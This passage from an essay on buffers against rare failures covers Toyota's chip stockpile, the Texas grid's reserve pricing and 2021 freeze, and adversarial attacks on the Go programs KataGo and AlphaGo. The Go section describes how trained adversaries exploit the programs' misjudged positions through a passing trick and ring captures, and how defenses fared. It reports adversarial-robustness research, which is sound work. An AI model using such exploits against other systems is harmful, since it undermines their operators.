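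The evidence about the stockpile's early years is thin. Shirouzu relied on four unnamed people, two of them Toyota engineers. Five years earlier, Reuters' *Toyota, Other Major Japanese Firms Hit by Quake Damage, Supply Disruptions* (2016) had reported that Renesas was not holding extra inventory to manage risk. Renesas had instead begun to standardize its chips so that a second plant could make them. Either Renesas started stockpiling for Toyota after 2011, or other firms held the chips in the early years.

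### Why other parts stayed on just-in-time delivery

In April 2016, earthquakes in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, damaged a factory where Toyota's affiliate Aisin made door parts. Toyota had to suspend production at most of its Japanese assembly plants for about a week. An Aisin spokesman told Reuters that the company, as a Toyota affiliate, didn't hold significant inventory and would not normally have had even a week's worth. Aisin planned to make the parts at its other factories. It lifted machines and molds out of the damaged buildings by crane and sent them to plants elsewhere.

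Some door parts are probably as cheap to store as chips, so storage cost alone doesn't explain the different treatment. A better explanation is that Aisin could move production much faster than a chip maker. A car factory can often make up a lost week with overtime, so many of its sales are only delayed, but four lost months are harder to make up, and each missing part then costs the factory more.

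Besides adding storage and interest costs, spare stock may hide supply problems from Toyota. A spokesman told Shirouzu that lean inventories were partly meant to make the company sensitive to inefficiencies and risks in its supply chain. A warehouse full of door parts, for example, could hide an unreliable supplier for months. The spokesman called the chip stockpile "a classic lean solution" because it dealt with a bottleneck that the lean approach had helped to identify.

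For door parts, then, the cheapest protection may be factories that can take over each other's work, in which case an optimizer has no reason to hold much stock. But Toyota would have behaved in much the same way if it had kept its old habits wherever the 2011 disaster hadn't forced it to change. It did use other stock after an earthquake on the Noto peninsula in January 2024, when it kept its Japanese assembly plants running with parts stored outside the affected area.

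### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people bought more electronic goods, and their makers competed with carmakers for chips. Harman, which makes audio and display systems for cars, was running short of chips by November 2020. Its agreement with Toyota required it to put Toyota first and to keep enough chips to supply Toyota for at least four months. By early 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had all slowed or stopped some production, while Toyota was raising its output.

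Barrett reports that General Motors cut production by 278,000 vehicles through May and that Ford had to halve its global production in the second quarter. Toyota largely kept to its targets until May. It expected factory closures from the chip shortage to reduce its output in Japan by 20,000 vehicles, less than 1% of the year's production there. In March, a fire stopped the same Renesas plant that the earthquake had disabled in 2011, a disruption very close to the one Toyota had prepared for. The plant didn't resume full production until the end of June.

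Then, on August 19, Toyota announced that it would cut its global production for September by 40%. DW's *Toyota cuts production amid chip shortage, COVID* (2021) gives the original plan as just under 900,000 vehicles. Toyota built 512,765, according to The Japan Times.

Toyota's *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021) attributes the production cuts mainly to COVID-19 outbreaks in Southeast Asia, which closed factories in countries including Malaysia and Vietnam and left the company short of some parts. It mentions tighter chip supplies second. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, however, described the chip shortage as a major reason for the September cut. Toyota didn't publish how many cars it lost to each cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how well its chip stockpile was holding up.

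Even a full stock of chips would not have saved September's production. A company with chips for 900,000 cars and other parts for 500,000 can build only 500,000 cars until more of the other parts arrive. Toyota had stockpiled the part that was hardest to replace, but the infections cut off parts that it normally expected to replace quickly. Toyota was trying its usual remedy of moving production to other regions, but lockdowns in various places made it difficult to keep suppliers operating.

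The cuts cost Toyota less than their size suggests. It sold 700,122 vehicles in September, about 187,000 more than it built, so its stock of finished cars served as another buffer. It lowered its production forecast for the year to March 2022 from 9.3 million vehicles to 9 million, but kept its operating profit forecast at 2.5 trillion yen. Other gains may have made up for the lost cars. Still, a company that expects to build 300,000 fewer cars and earn the same profit has only a weak financial reason to pay for more protection, even if its customers have to wait.

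Evidence of the stockpile's limits is clearer from the following year. Toyota expected chip shortages to hold its November 2022 output to about 800,000 vehicles and to keep the year's total below its forecast of 9.7 million. By then, the shortage had lasted about two years.

How long a stock lasts depends on how far deliveries fall:

months until the stock runs out = S / (1 − f)

where S is the number of months' supply in stock and f is the share of normal needs that suppliers can still deliver. A stock of four months lasts four months if deliveries stop completely. If suppliers can still deliver 80% of what the company needs, it lasts 20 months. But it always runs out eventually if deliveries stay below needs, and the company then has to cut output to match them.

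### Why rivals held less

Toyota doesn't appear to have stockpiled chips until it had lost months of normal production, although two milder disruptions had already shown that one damaged supplier could stop a carmaker. The Kobe earthquake of 1995 damaged 13 supplier sites, and Toyota closed all its Japanese assembly plants because it lacked brake calipers and audio parts. It lost production of about 20,000 cars. In 2007, another earthquake stopped a factory that made piston rings, and most of Japan's large carmakers had to halt or reduce production. The case is good evidence that a company will pay for a buffer once it understands a risk, but much weaker evidence that companies will understand their risks in time.

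Toyota's rivals had seen the same disaster in 2011, and some had suffered from it. Honda and Nissan also built supplier databases. Honda was already holding extra stock of parts made at only one site before an earthquake stopped several of its plants in 2004. The lack of a supplier map therefore can't be the whole reason they were less prepared than Toyota.

Cost probably played some part. CBT News, an American publication for car dealers, mentions "the high cost of building resilient supply chains". But the chips in shortest supply in 2021 were mainstream ones, and a carmaker may have found it harder to get suppliers to store them than to pay for them. Tu Le, an industry consultant, told Barrett that most carmakers don't manage their suppliers as closely as Toyota does. Toyota also had Denso within its group, and it gave suppliers back some of the price cuts it demanded.

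Toyota's knowledge of chips may have mattered too. It opened a chip factory in 1989 and designed and made some of its own chips until it transferred the factory to Denso in 2019. Toyota tries to understand all the technology in its cars, while many other carmakers have left the newest and most specialized chips to large parts suppliers. A company that buys a braking system as a sealed unit may not know which chips are inside, so it can't ask anyone to store them. Oliver Ganser, who chairs a European project to build a shared supplier database, said the industry took a long time to recognize that it had too little oversight of its supply chains.

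On this evidence, Toyota's rivals held fewer chips mainly because they had weaker ties to their suppliers and knew less about them. That fits the reply well, since better-informed managers would have had more reason to hold chips. But much of the evidence comes from Toyota's engineers, or from consultants explaining the shortage afterward. None of it includes a rival's pre-2021 estimate of how likely a long chip shortage was. A carmaker outside Japan could reasonably have thought the risk smaller than Toyota did.

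Some of Toyota's advantage also came at other companies' expense, because when Harman put Toyota first, it had fewer chips left for its other customers. Building up stock in quiet years does little harm, because chip factories have time to make more. Buying extra during a shortage does more harm. S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, found that stockpiling made the 2021 shortage worse.

### Nexperia, memory chips and another earthquake

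A new chip shortage in autumn 2025 began with a political dispute. The Dutch government placed Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars, under state oversight, and China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips. Nissan cut production at its Kyushu plant by 900 vehicles one week, and Reuters' *Nissan Cuts Domestic Production on Nexperia Chip Shortage* (2025) reported a further cut of 1,400. Honda shut or slowed plants in North America, according to the trade newspaper DIGITIMES.

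Leussink and Shiraki (2025) reported in *Toyota does not face immediate chip shortage from Nexperia, CEO says* that Toyota's chief executive, Koji Sato, saw some risk but no immediate shortage. The company's finance chief said in November that the dispute had not directly affected it. CBT News notes that Toyota keeps months of chips in stock and that most manufacturers still don't. The stock probably helped, but other factors did too. DIGITIMES found that one Toyota group supplier, Toyota Boshoku, had enough inventory, while another, Toyoda Gosei, had escaped trouble because it used very few Nexperia chips.

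A stockpile is less useful against the shortage of memory chips that followed. Memory makers have moved capacity to chips for AI data centers. S&P Global (2026) found that the price of one common type of automotive memory rose about 70% in the year to January 2026. Bouchaud and S (2025), also writing for S&P Global, warned that extra inventory could delay the effects but not correct a lasting imbalance between supply and demand.

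A long-term contract can protect a buyer better in this situation because it gives the buyer a claim on future production. Counterpoint Research reports that the memory maker Micron has signed such agreements with Denso, Harman and other parts suppliers, and directly with Ford and General Motors. In 2021, when Ford was short of chips, its chief executive suggested that the company would deal directly with chip makers. Like Toyota, Ford changed its approach after a loss, but chose a different kind of protection. Toyota is also cutting overseas production in 2026, but Xinhua's *Toyota to further cut overseas output amid supply disruptions, weak demand* attributes this to conflict in the Middle East and weak sales.

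Another earthquake struck Kumamoto on July 28, 2026. Toyota stopped three plants in Kyushu and later idled one in Aichi, more than 600 kilometers from the earthquake. Kelly, Shiraki and colleagues (2026) report in *Japan quake halts auto and chip plants, testing supply chain resilience* that Aisin's factory shook harder than in 2016 but suffered no major damage. Aisin's finance chief credited work since then to strengthen the site, which was another way to protect production without holding more stock.

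Toyota reported no damage to its own plants, and the three in Kyushu restarted on August 6 and 7 (Scarabotto 2026, *Após terremoto, fábricas da Toyota retomam atividades no Japão*). But a typhoon was approaching, and Toyota planned to stop 17 of its 28 Japanese production lines from August 7 (Dexter 2026, *Toyota временно остановит девять заводов*). Avto-magazin's *Neverjetna smola za Toyoto. Najpšrej jih je prizadel potres, sedaj pa še* (2026) attributes the stoppage to interrupted deliveries, so the problem was again a lack of parts. The stoppage probably cost Toyota little, since several of its plants were due to close for a summer holiday the next day. Toyota had begun preparing for months without new chips fifteen years earlier, but a storm that delayed ordinary parts could still stop more than half of its production lines in Japan.

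## Power reserves in Texas and the freeze of February 2021

Toyota has never published what its chip stockpile is worth, but the Texas power market put an explicit price on spare generating capacity every five minutes from 2014 onward. Other electricity systems in North America set a minimum amount of spare capacity, while Texas relied on prices to attract it. Texas is therefore close to a full-scale trial of the idea that a system will pay for buffers if their value is known. In February 2021, a freeze stopped so many Texas power plants at once that more than 4.5 million people lost power.

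### How Texas priced its reserves

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. It must match supply to demand continuously, so it needs operating reserves, which are plants that can raise their output within an hour or so. If reserves run too low, ERCOT must order power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

In the slides of a talk, *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve*, ERCOT manager Ryan King explains why reserves need a price. King uses the example of February 2, 2011, when Texas had power cuts during an earlier freeze. Electricity prices reached their legal maximum for part of the day but were lower at other times, even though some customers still had no power. A plant owner looking at those prices would not have known how badly the grid needed another megawatt.

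The operating reserve demand curve, which ERCOT introduced in 2014, was meant to fix this. ERCOT's *ORDC OBD Revisions for PUCT Project 48551* (2019) sets out the method. For each past hour, ERCOT compares the reserves it expected an hour ahead with the reserves it actually had, and fits a bell curve to the differences. Let F(z) be the probability, on that bell curve, that reserves fall short of the forecast by z or less. Let R be the current reserves and X the level that ERCOT treats as empty. Then

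chance of running short = 1 − F(R − X)

and the chance is 1 whenever R is at or below X. ERCOT multiplies this by what a shortage would cost:

reserve price = chance of running short × (V − C)

V is the value of lost load, the assumed cost to customers of going without one megawatt-hour (roughly what an American home uses in a month). C is the current price of energy. Buyers pay C plus the reserve price, so subtracting C keeps the total from exceeding V. The full formula averages two probabilities of running short, because some reserves can respond immediately while others need half an hour to start.

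In February 2021, V was $9,000 and X was 2,000 megawatts (MW). ERCOT had also shifted the mean of the bell curve by half a standard deviation, which made shortages look more likely than the records implied. The *2020 State of the Market Report* (2021) by Potomac Economics, the Texas market's monitor, puts the resulting price at about $2,300 with reserves at 3,000 MW. Energy cost about $26 on average in 2020, so that price implies a 2,300/(9,000 − 26), or about 26%, chance of running short. If energy already cost $1,000, the same chance would add 0.26 × 8,000, or about $2,100. With reserves at 2,000 MW, the total price was always $9,000.

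This applies the newsvendor's calculation to one more megawatt. Under the curve, plant owners received somewhat more than a risk-neutral buyer would have paid. Without the shift in the bell curve, the price at 3,000 MW would have been about $1,400.

The payments seem large enough to affect plant owners' behavior. According to ERCOT (2022), a reserve price of about $10 covers the cost of starting a typical gas turbine for four hours. The shift raised the level at which the price reached $10 as reserves fell, from 5,770 MW to 6,720 MW, giving owners a reason to start their plants earlier.

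### The best amount of spare capacity, a month before the freeze

The reserve price also affects how many plants companies build. In *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, a report for ERCOT dated January 15, 2021, Carden and Dombrowsky calculated how much capacity Texas ought to have in 2024.

They measured reserves by the reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds expected peak demand. They simulated eight margins, using 40 years of weather records, five possible errors in the demand forecast and 50 random sets of plant breakdowns. That gave 10,000 simulated years for each margin. A higher margin costs more in new plants but reduces shortages, and the total cost was lowest at 11%.

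A new gas turbine cost $93,500 a year for each megawatt. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, preventing about ten hours of power cuts a year would be enough to cover that cost. Carden and Dombrowsky expected the market to settle above the optimum, at 12.25%, because the reserve price was higher than the true value of reserves during moderate shortages. One reason was that the price curve worked as if reserves had run out at 2,000 MW, whereas past emergencies suggested that power cuts would begin nearer 1,000 MW.

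So far, the Texas market fits the reply to the critics very well. A risk-neutral calculation justified a buffer, and the price was high enough to pay for a slightly larger one.

But the study defined the problem as meeting peak demand in summer. A footnote says it did not model "common mode failures related to winter weather extremes" or problems with gas delivery. In its simulations, plants could produce more in cold weather. The standard new turbine had a capacity of 352 MW in summer and 371 MW the rest of the year. Those figures are reasonable for a working turbine, but the model did not include the possibility that cold weather would stop it from working.

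### What happened in February 2021

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee the reliability of the American grid, jointly investigated the outages. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), describes an arctic front that brought temperatures of 6°F to Austin and 10°F to Houston. Power plants failed quickly in the early hours of February 15. When supply falls below demand, the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops, and if it stays too low, generators disconnect to protect themselves. At one point ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had nine minutes to keep about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting and possibly blacking out the entire grid. It did so by cutting off power to customers.

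From the morning of February 15 to the early afternoon of February 17, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the record winter demand of 69,871 MW that ERCOT's grid had reached the evening before the worst failures. ERCOT ordered power cuts that lasted almost three days and reached 20,000 MW. FERC (2021) calls them the largest manually controlled power cuts in American history. At least 210 people died in the freeze, most of them from causes connected to the loss of power, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

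Before each winter, ERCOT publishes an assessment that tests the grid against several bad scenarios. The table compares the most severe scenario for the winter of 2020–21 with what happened.

| | Worst case in the assessment | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Generation out of action | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for 54 hours |
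| Outcome | 1,352 MW to spare | Power cuts of up to 20,000 MW |

ERCOT underestimated demand by nearly 10,000 MW and the loss of generation by about 20,000 MW, so roughly two thirds of the error was on the supply side. Its assessment considered unusually weak winds, which would have removed another 5,279 MW, but not together with extreme demand and extreme breakdowns. FERC and NERC calculate that combining all three would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. That would have been a useful warning, but the combined scenario would still have put lost generation at only about 19,000 MW.

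NERC (2020) reported before the winter that ERCOT expected no reliability problems, and its figures put Texas's reserve margin at 49.8%, or about 27,000 MW above expected demand. The margin was this large because Texas builds for summer, when demand is higher. But according to a later NERC presentation, the assessment also flagged ERCOT for extra risk in extreme weather.

### Why the plants failed together

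Power plants in the northern United States usually have their boilers and turbines indoors. Many southern plants leave them in the open so that heat doesn't build up in summer. This design protects against the more likely problem, but it leaves pipes and instruments exposed when temperatures fall well below freezing.

Across Texas and the neighboring regions that the storm hit, freezing caused 44% of the plant failures and fuel problems caused 31%. Most of the fuel problems were shortages of natural gas, which fueled about half of ERCOT's generating capacity. Gas wells bring up water along with the gas, and the water froze. On the worst day, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half of its January average. Many power plants also had gas contracts that didn't guarantee delivery, and they competed for gas with homes that needed heating.

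The gas and power shortages then made each other worse. Over a fifth of the fall in gas production came from wells and other gas facilities losing electricity, either because of the ordered cuts or because the weather had brought down power lines. The lack of gas in turn shut down power plants. ERCOT (2021) told Congress that it had no real-time access to information on gas supply, so it could not follow this as it happened.

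The February 2021 freeze in Texas caused a common-cause failure, which can greatly increase the risk of a shortage even if each plant breaks down no more often than before.

Suppose a grid has 100 equal plants, each out of action 5% of the time, and demand never requires more than 85 of them. If the plants fail independently, five are out on average, and more than 15 are out in only about one of every 27,000 checks, so the grid looks extremely safe.

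Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a freeze that stops exactly half the plants, and each plant fails about 4.5% of the time in other weather, which keeps its overall failure rate at 5%. The table compares the two grids.

| Plants out at once | Independent failures | With a 1% chance of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| More than 10 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| More than 15 | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| 50 or more | Less than one in a trillion trillion trillion | 1.0% |

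With the freeze, a shortage is about 270 times more likely and far worse, leaving the grid 35 plants short. Yet the average number of plants out and each plant's individual record are the same in both cases. An analyst who compared two plants would find a correlation of only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. With only a few mild years of data, the analyst would find no connection.

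Carden and Dombrowsky used an average failure rate of 5.9% and drew breakdowns plant by plant from past records. They point out that this method captures the rare cases when several plants happen to break down at once. In the example, chance breakdowns almost never take out more than 15 plants, while the freeze takes out 50.

The reserve price had a similar weakness. It relied on a bell curve of errors in forecasts made one hour ahead. That curve is reasonable for deciding whether to start another turbine the same afternoon, but an owner can learn little from it about whether a plant will survive a freeze that comes once in decades.

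### The warnings after 2011

The risk of such a freeze was already known. After the power cuts of February 2011, FERC and NERC published an inquiry that recommended winter protection for power plants. They repeated the advice after a cold spell in 2018, and plant owners heard it again at regional workshops every year. ERCOT and the regional reliability body began inspecting plants in the winter of 2011–12, and usually visited 75 to 80 generating units a year.

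These efforts achieved little. Inspectors could check whether an owner was following its winter plan, but found it hard to tell whether the plan was any good. In 2021, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan. Nearly all the owners FERC and NERC surveyed had declared their preparations were complete or soon would be. Only 27% had changed their plans in the previous three years.

Inspectors found that many owners also couldn't say what temperature their equipment was designed to withstand. Across the affected regions, 81% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the plant's stated minimum, so the plants froze in weather they were supposed to survive.

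The 2011 freeze also did not show how bad the next one could be. Unplanned losses of generation across the affected regions were more than four times as large in 2021 as in 2011. Owners knew that freezes could stop plants, but even an owner who had studied 2011 closely might have prepared for a much smaller disaster.

### Who bore the cost of the blackouts

A plant owner with a perfect forecast might still have decided not to prepare for the freeze. When a plant freezes, its owner loses the income from selling power, but most of the remaining harm falls on people who have no heat, water or working refrigerator.

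The reserve price was partly an attempt to correct this. It raised the price of power to $9,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage, which gave owners a strong reason to keep their plants running. But this incentive is only fully effective if $9,000 is close to the real cost of losing a megawatt-hour in a blackout.

A later survey put the cost much higher. Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) found an average value of about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour power cut across ERCOT. The cost of the 2021 blackouts may have been higher still. FERC and NERC cite an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. If the ordered cuts had stayed at their peak of 20,000 MW for three full days, they would have come to 1.44 million megawatt-hours. Dividing the losses by that figure gives $56,000 to $90,000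 per megawatt-hour, and the real cuts were smaller. (Fallen power lines caused part of the losses, though, and no power plant could have prevented that.)

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a 54-hour emergency during which power sells for $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A plant that freezes loses $486,000 in sales for each megawatt of capacity, so protecting it is worth at most $4,860 a year to the owner on average. If the power is worth $35,000 per megawatt-hour to the public, the same protection is worth $18,900 a year to them. If it costs $10,000 a year, the owner should refuse to pay for it, even though the public would gain almost twice what it costs.

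A plant owner has less reason to winterize if others don't prepare their parts of the system. A winterized gas plant earns nothing if the gas wells have frozen. The companies that ran the wells had no direct share in the reserve price, so a high price for electricity gave them little reason to protect their equipment.

Plant owners faced no penalty to make up for the weak incentive. According to *What Went Wrong In Texas* (2021), by the renewable energy trade group American Clean Power, about 14,000 MW of coal and gas plants were offline for maintenance in the week before the blackouts. ERCOT issued a notice asking offline plants to return, but owners could ignore it without penalty. The trade group has an interest in blaming coal and gas. FERC and NERC seem to have recognized the wider problem, because they recommended both requiring winter protection and giving owners a chance to recover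 its cost.

### Would a better model or a better objective have helped more?

Carden and Dombrowsky's study lets us estimate the effect of a better objective without a better model. When they raised the value of lost load from $9,000 to $30,000, close to Brattle Group's later figure, the best reserve margin rose only from 11% to 13.25%, or about 1,800 MW of extra capacity. ERCOT was short by up to 20,000 MW during the freeze. Because the model contained no freezes, the higher value mostly added protection against hot summers.

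Better information would probably have helped ERCOT plan its emergency response, and would have made the published margin look much less reassuring. But ERCOT didn't own the plants and couldn't order their owners to protect them. The owners had ten years of specific advice, and many did little with it. Some may have underestimated the danger, and others may have judged correctly that protection wouldn't pay. The inquiry doesn't separate the two groups, so it's unclear what share of the failures each explains.

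Most likely, the model error explains why Texas believed its buffer was adequate, while the objective does more to explain why the 2011 warnings had so little effect. Correcting only one of them would have left much of the problem in place.

More reserves of the same kind would have been a poor remedy. In the example with 100 plants, the grid needs 85 running during a freeze that stops half of the unprotected ones. It could reach 85 by building 70 more plants of the same type, since half of the 170 would keep running. It could also reach 85 by insulating 70 of its existing plants, which would all keep running along with half of the other 30. Insulating 70 plants is likely to be far cheaper than building 70.

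ERCOT lost about 41% of the 82,500 MW it had expected to have. If new plants had failed at the same rate, it would have needed about 34,000 MW more capacity to avoid 20,000 MW of power cuts. Building that capacity with new gas turbines would cost about $3.2 billion a year. Based on the Dallas estimate of the losses, the reserve would pay for itself if a freeze like this came once every 25 to 40 years. This assumes the new plants could get gas, but there wasn't enough for the plants Texas already had.

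Winter protection would have been much more effective. FERC reports that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have reduced outages in ERCOT by 67%.

Connections to other grids are another alternative, and they work on the same principle as the shared blood store. The neighboring Southwest Power Pool lost an average of 20,000 MW of generation for over four days, about 46% of its peak demand that week. ERCOT's loss was about 49% of its peak demand. Yet the Southwest Power Pool's ordered cuts reached only 2,718 MW and lasted a little over four hours in total. It could import large amounts of power from regions farther east that had escaped the cold, whereas ERCOT's connections could carry only 1,220 MW. Imports don't explain the whole difference, because the Southwest Power Pool also started the winter with a larger reserve margin.

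### What Texas has changed

The freeze initially lowered the price of reserves. ERCOT's rules set the value of lost load equal to the maximum price of power, and reduced that maximum for the rest of the year once a typical plant had earned a certain amount. February's high prices pushed earnings past that amount, so from March 4, 2021, the value of lost load was $2,000 instead of $9,000, although blackouts had not become any less harmful.

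In January 2022, the value of lost load went up to $5,000, and ERCOT began treating reserves as empty at 3,000 MW instead of 2,000 MW.

| | February 2021 | From January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lost load | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Reserves that count as empty | 2,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Price with 3,000 MW of reserves | About $2,300 | $5,000 |
| Price with 2,000 MW of reserves | $9,000 | $5,000 |

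Under the new curve, plants earned more for preventing a shortage and less during a severe one. ERCOT found that the reserve price now reached $10 when reserves were still at 9,300 MW, which gave plants reason to start much sooner. But an owner who prepared for a 54-hour freeze could now expect to save at most $270,000 of sales per megawatt, down from $486,000. *Texas PUC Approves ERCOT's ORDC Modifications* (Kleckner, 2023) reports that regulators approved further changes in August 2023 to keep and attract plants that can run on demand.

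Compulsory winter protection avoids the problem of weak incentives, because owners have to comply whether or not it pays. Texas regulators adopted a weatherization standard for the electricity industry in October 2021. ERCOT (2021) accounted for the standard and for voluntary work by gas companies in its assessment for the following winter, which also included a wider set of extreme scenarios. However, ERCOT based its ordinary estimate of plant failures, 8,988 MW, on records from the previous three winters and excluded the second half of February 2021 as exceptional. That is defensible for an estimate of a normal winter, but a planner who relied on the estimate would again be using a model in which plants don't freeze together.

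Texas also now has a reliability standard. Planners elsewhere have usually aimed for power cuts no more than once in ten years, a target under which a brief local cut and a three-day disaster each count as one event. The Texas Administrative Code also requires that a power cut last less than 12 hours and be small enough for utilities to rotate safely, so that no neighborhood stays dark throughout. Each limit has a 1% tolerance. ERCOT had to begin testing the grid against the standard in January 2026, and had recommended using the $35,000 value of lost load in its planning. These rules bring the objective much closer to the harm people suffer, but they still depend on simulations, and a freeze with a probability near 1% is at the edge of what the tolerance allows.

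In December 2025, ERCOT replaced its single reserve curve with a market in which it schedules energy and reserves together every five minutes, using a separate demand curve for each type of reserve. Potomac Economics notes that regulators originally picked the single curve because it was easier to introduce than such a market. The new design should make better use of working plants, but it can't prevent plants from freezing.

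ERCOT got through the freezes of December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering power cuts, even though demand in each exceeded the 2021 record. Winter protection probably helped. But Texas had also added a great deal of solar power and battery storage, and none of those freezes was as long and severe as the one in 2021.

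## Superhuman Go programs, and how stronger search can exploit a model's errors

Texas planners had to guess how often severe freezes come and how many plants each one would stop. The board game Go has no such uncertainty, because every program has the exact rules and chance plays no part. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The best programs are far stronger than any person.

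A Go program cannot calculate every possible game to its end, so it looks ahead along promising lines of play and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. Those estimates can still be wrong, even though the rules are exact.

### Why AlphaGo gave away points

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. In VentureBeat's *Google’s AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explains that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not the size of its lead. The program's training has the same objective, adjusting its play "towards the correct goal of winning games" (Silver, 2016).

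Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and must choose between two moves. One leads to a complicated fight and an average winning margin of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8. The other leads to a quiet ending and an average margin of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1. If the final margin follows a bell curve, AlphaGo wins 89% of the time with the fight and 98% with the quiet ending. Because it maximizes its chance of winning, it should choose the quiet ending and give up eight points of average margin. A program that maximized its average margin would correctly choose the fight.

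The habit can look careless. Okun, reporting from the match for the American Go Association, writes that professional players thought AlphaGo might waste a three-stone head start by giving its opponent many chances to catch up.

A contributor to the online discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that extra points might be worth keeping as a buffer against the program's blind spots. Suppose AlphaGo has a blind spot that would lose it 5 points if the opponent found it. Losing those points would make the quiet ending an almost certain loss, but the fight would still win 73% of the time. If the opponent has more than about a 10% chance of finding the blind spot, the fight is the better choice even for a program that maximizes only its chance of winning. AlphaGo could make this calculation only if it accounted for the possibility of a blind spot.

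AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and New Atlas quotes Hassabis describing a "gap in the knowledge of AlphaGo".

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched systematically for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo.

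The adversary's network started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, and once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions that searched further ahead. It had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, and it had to follow the normal rules.

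Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the version of KataGo with the passing defense, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The new adversary found a different weakness, luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring. Against the original KataGo, without the passing defense, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games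 when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misevaluates the rings. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

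That estimate explains why KataGo didn't protect itself. Suppose an extra stone would make the ring safe, but would lower KataGo's chance of winning by half a percentage point if the ring was already safe. If KataGo estimates the chance of losing the ring at 0.1%, the stone can add at most 0.1 percentage points to its chance of winning. On that estimate, KataGo should play elsewhere whatever value it assigned to a win, but that choice is disastrous if the real chance of capture is 90%.

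A large lead didn't help the program either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose. The extra stones were a large buffer, but the attack could destroy it, just as cold could disable additional gas turbines of the kind that froze in Texas.

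### Defenses and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

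In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defense after more than twice as much of the special practice, and also tested two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. The table shows how often attackers won after training against each defended program.

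| Defense | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move, after 6% as much training as KataGo had received.

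The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had practiced against. A new attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

These results partly support the reply to the critics. Once training included a particular attack, KataGo learned to guard against it, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding one. But each variation of the ring could defeat a program that had practiced on the others, even though a person can easily allow for the differences and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation. Being better informed about past attacks did not make KataGo's estimates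 of new ones reliable.

Self-play may be part of the reason, because a program that practices only against itself rarely needs to defend positions it would never create. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

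### Accidents don't search for weaknesses

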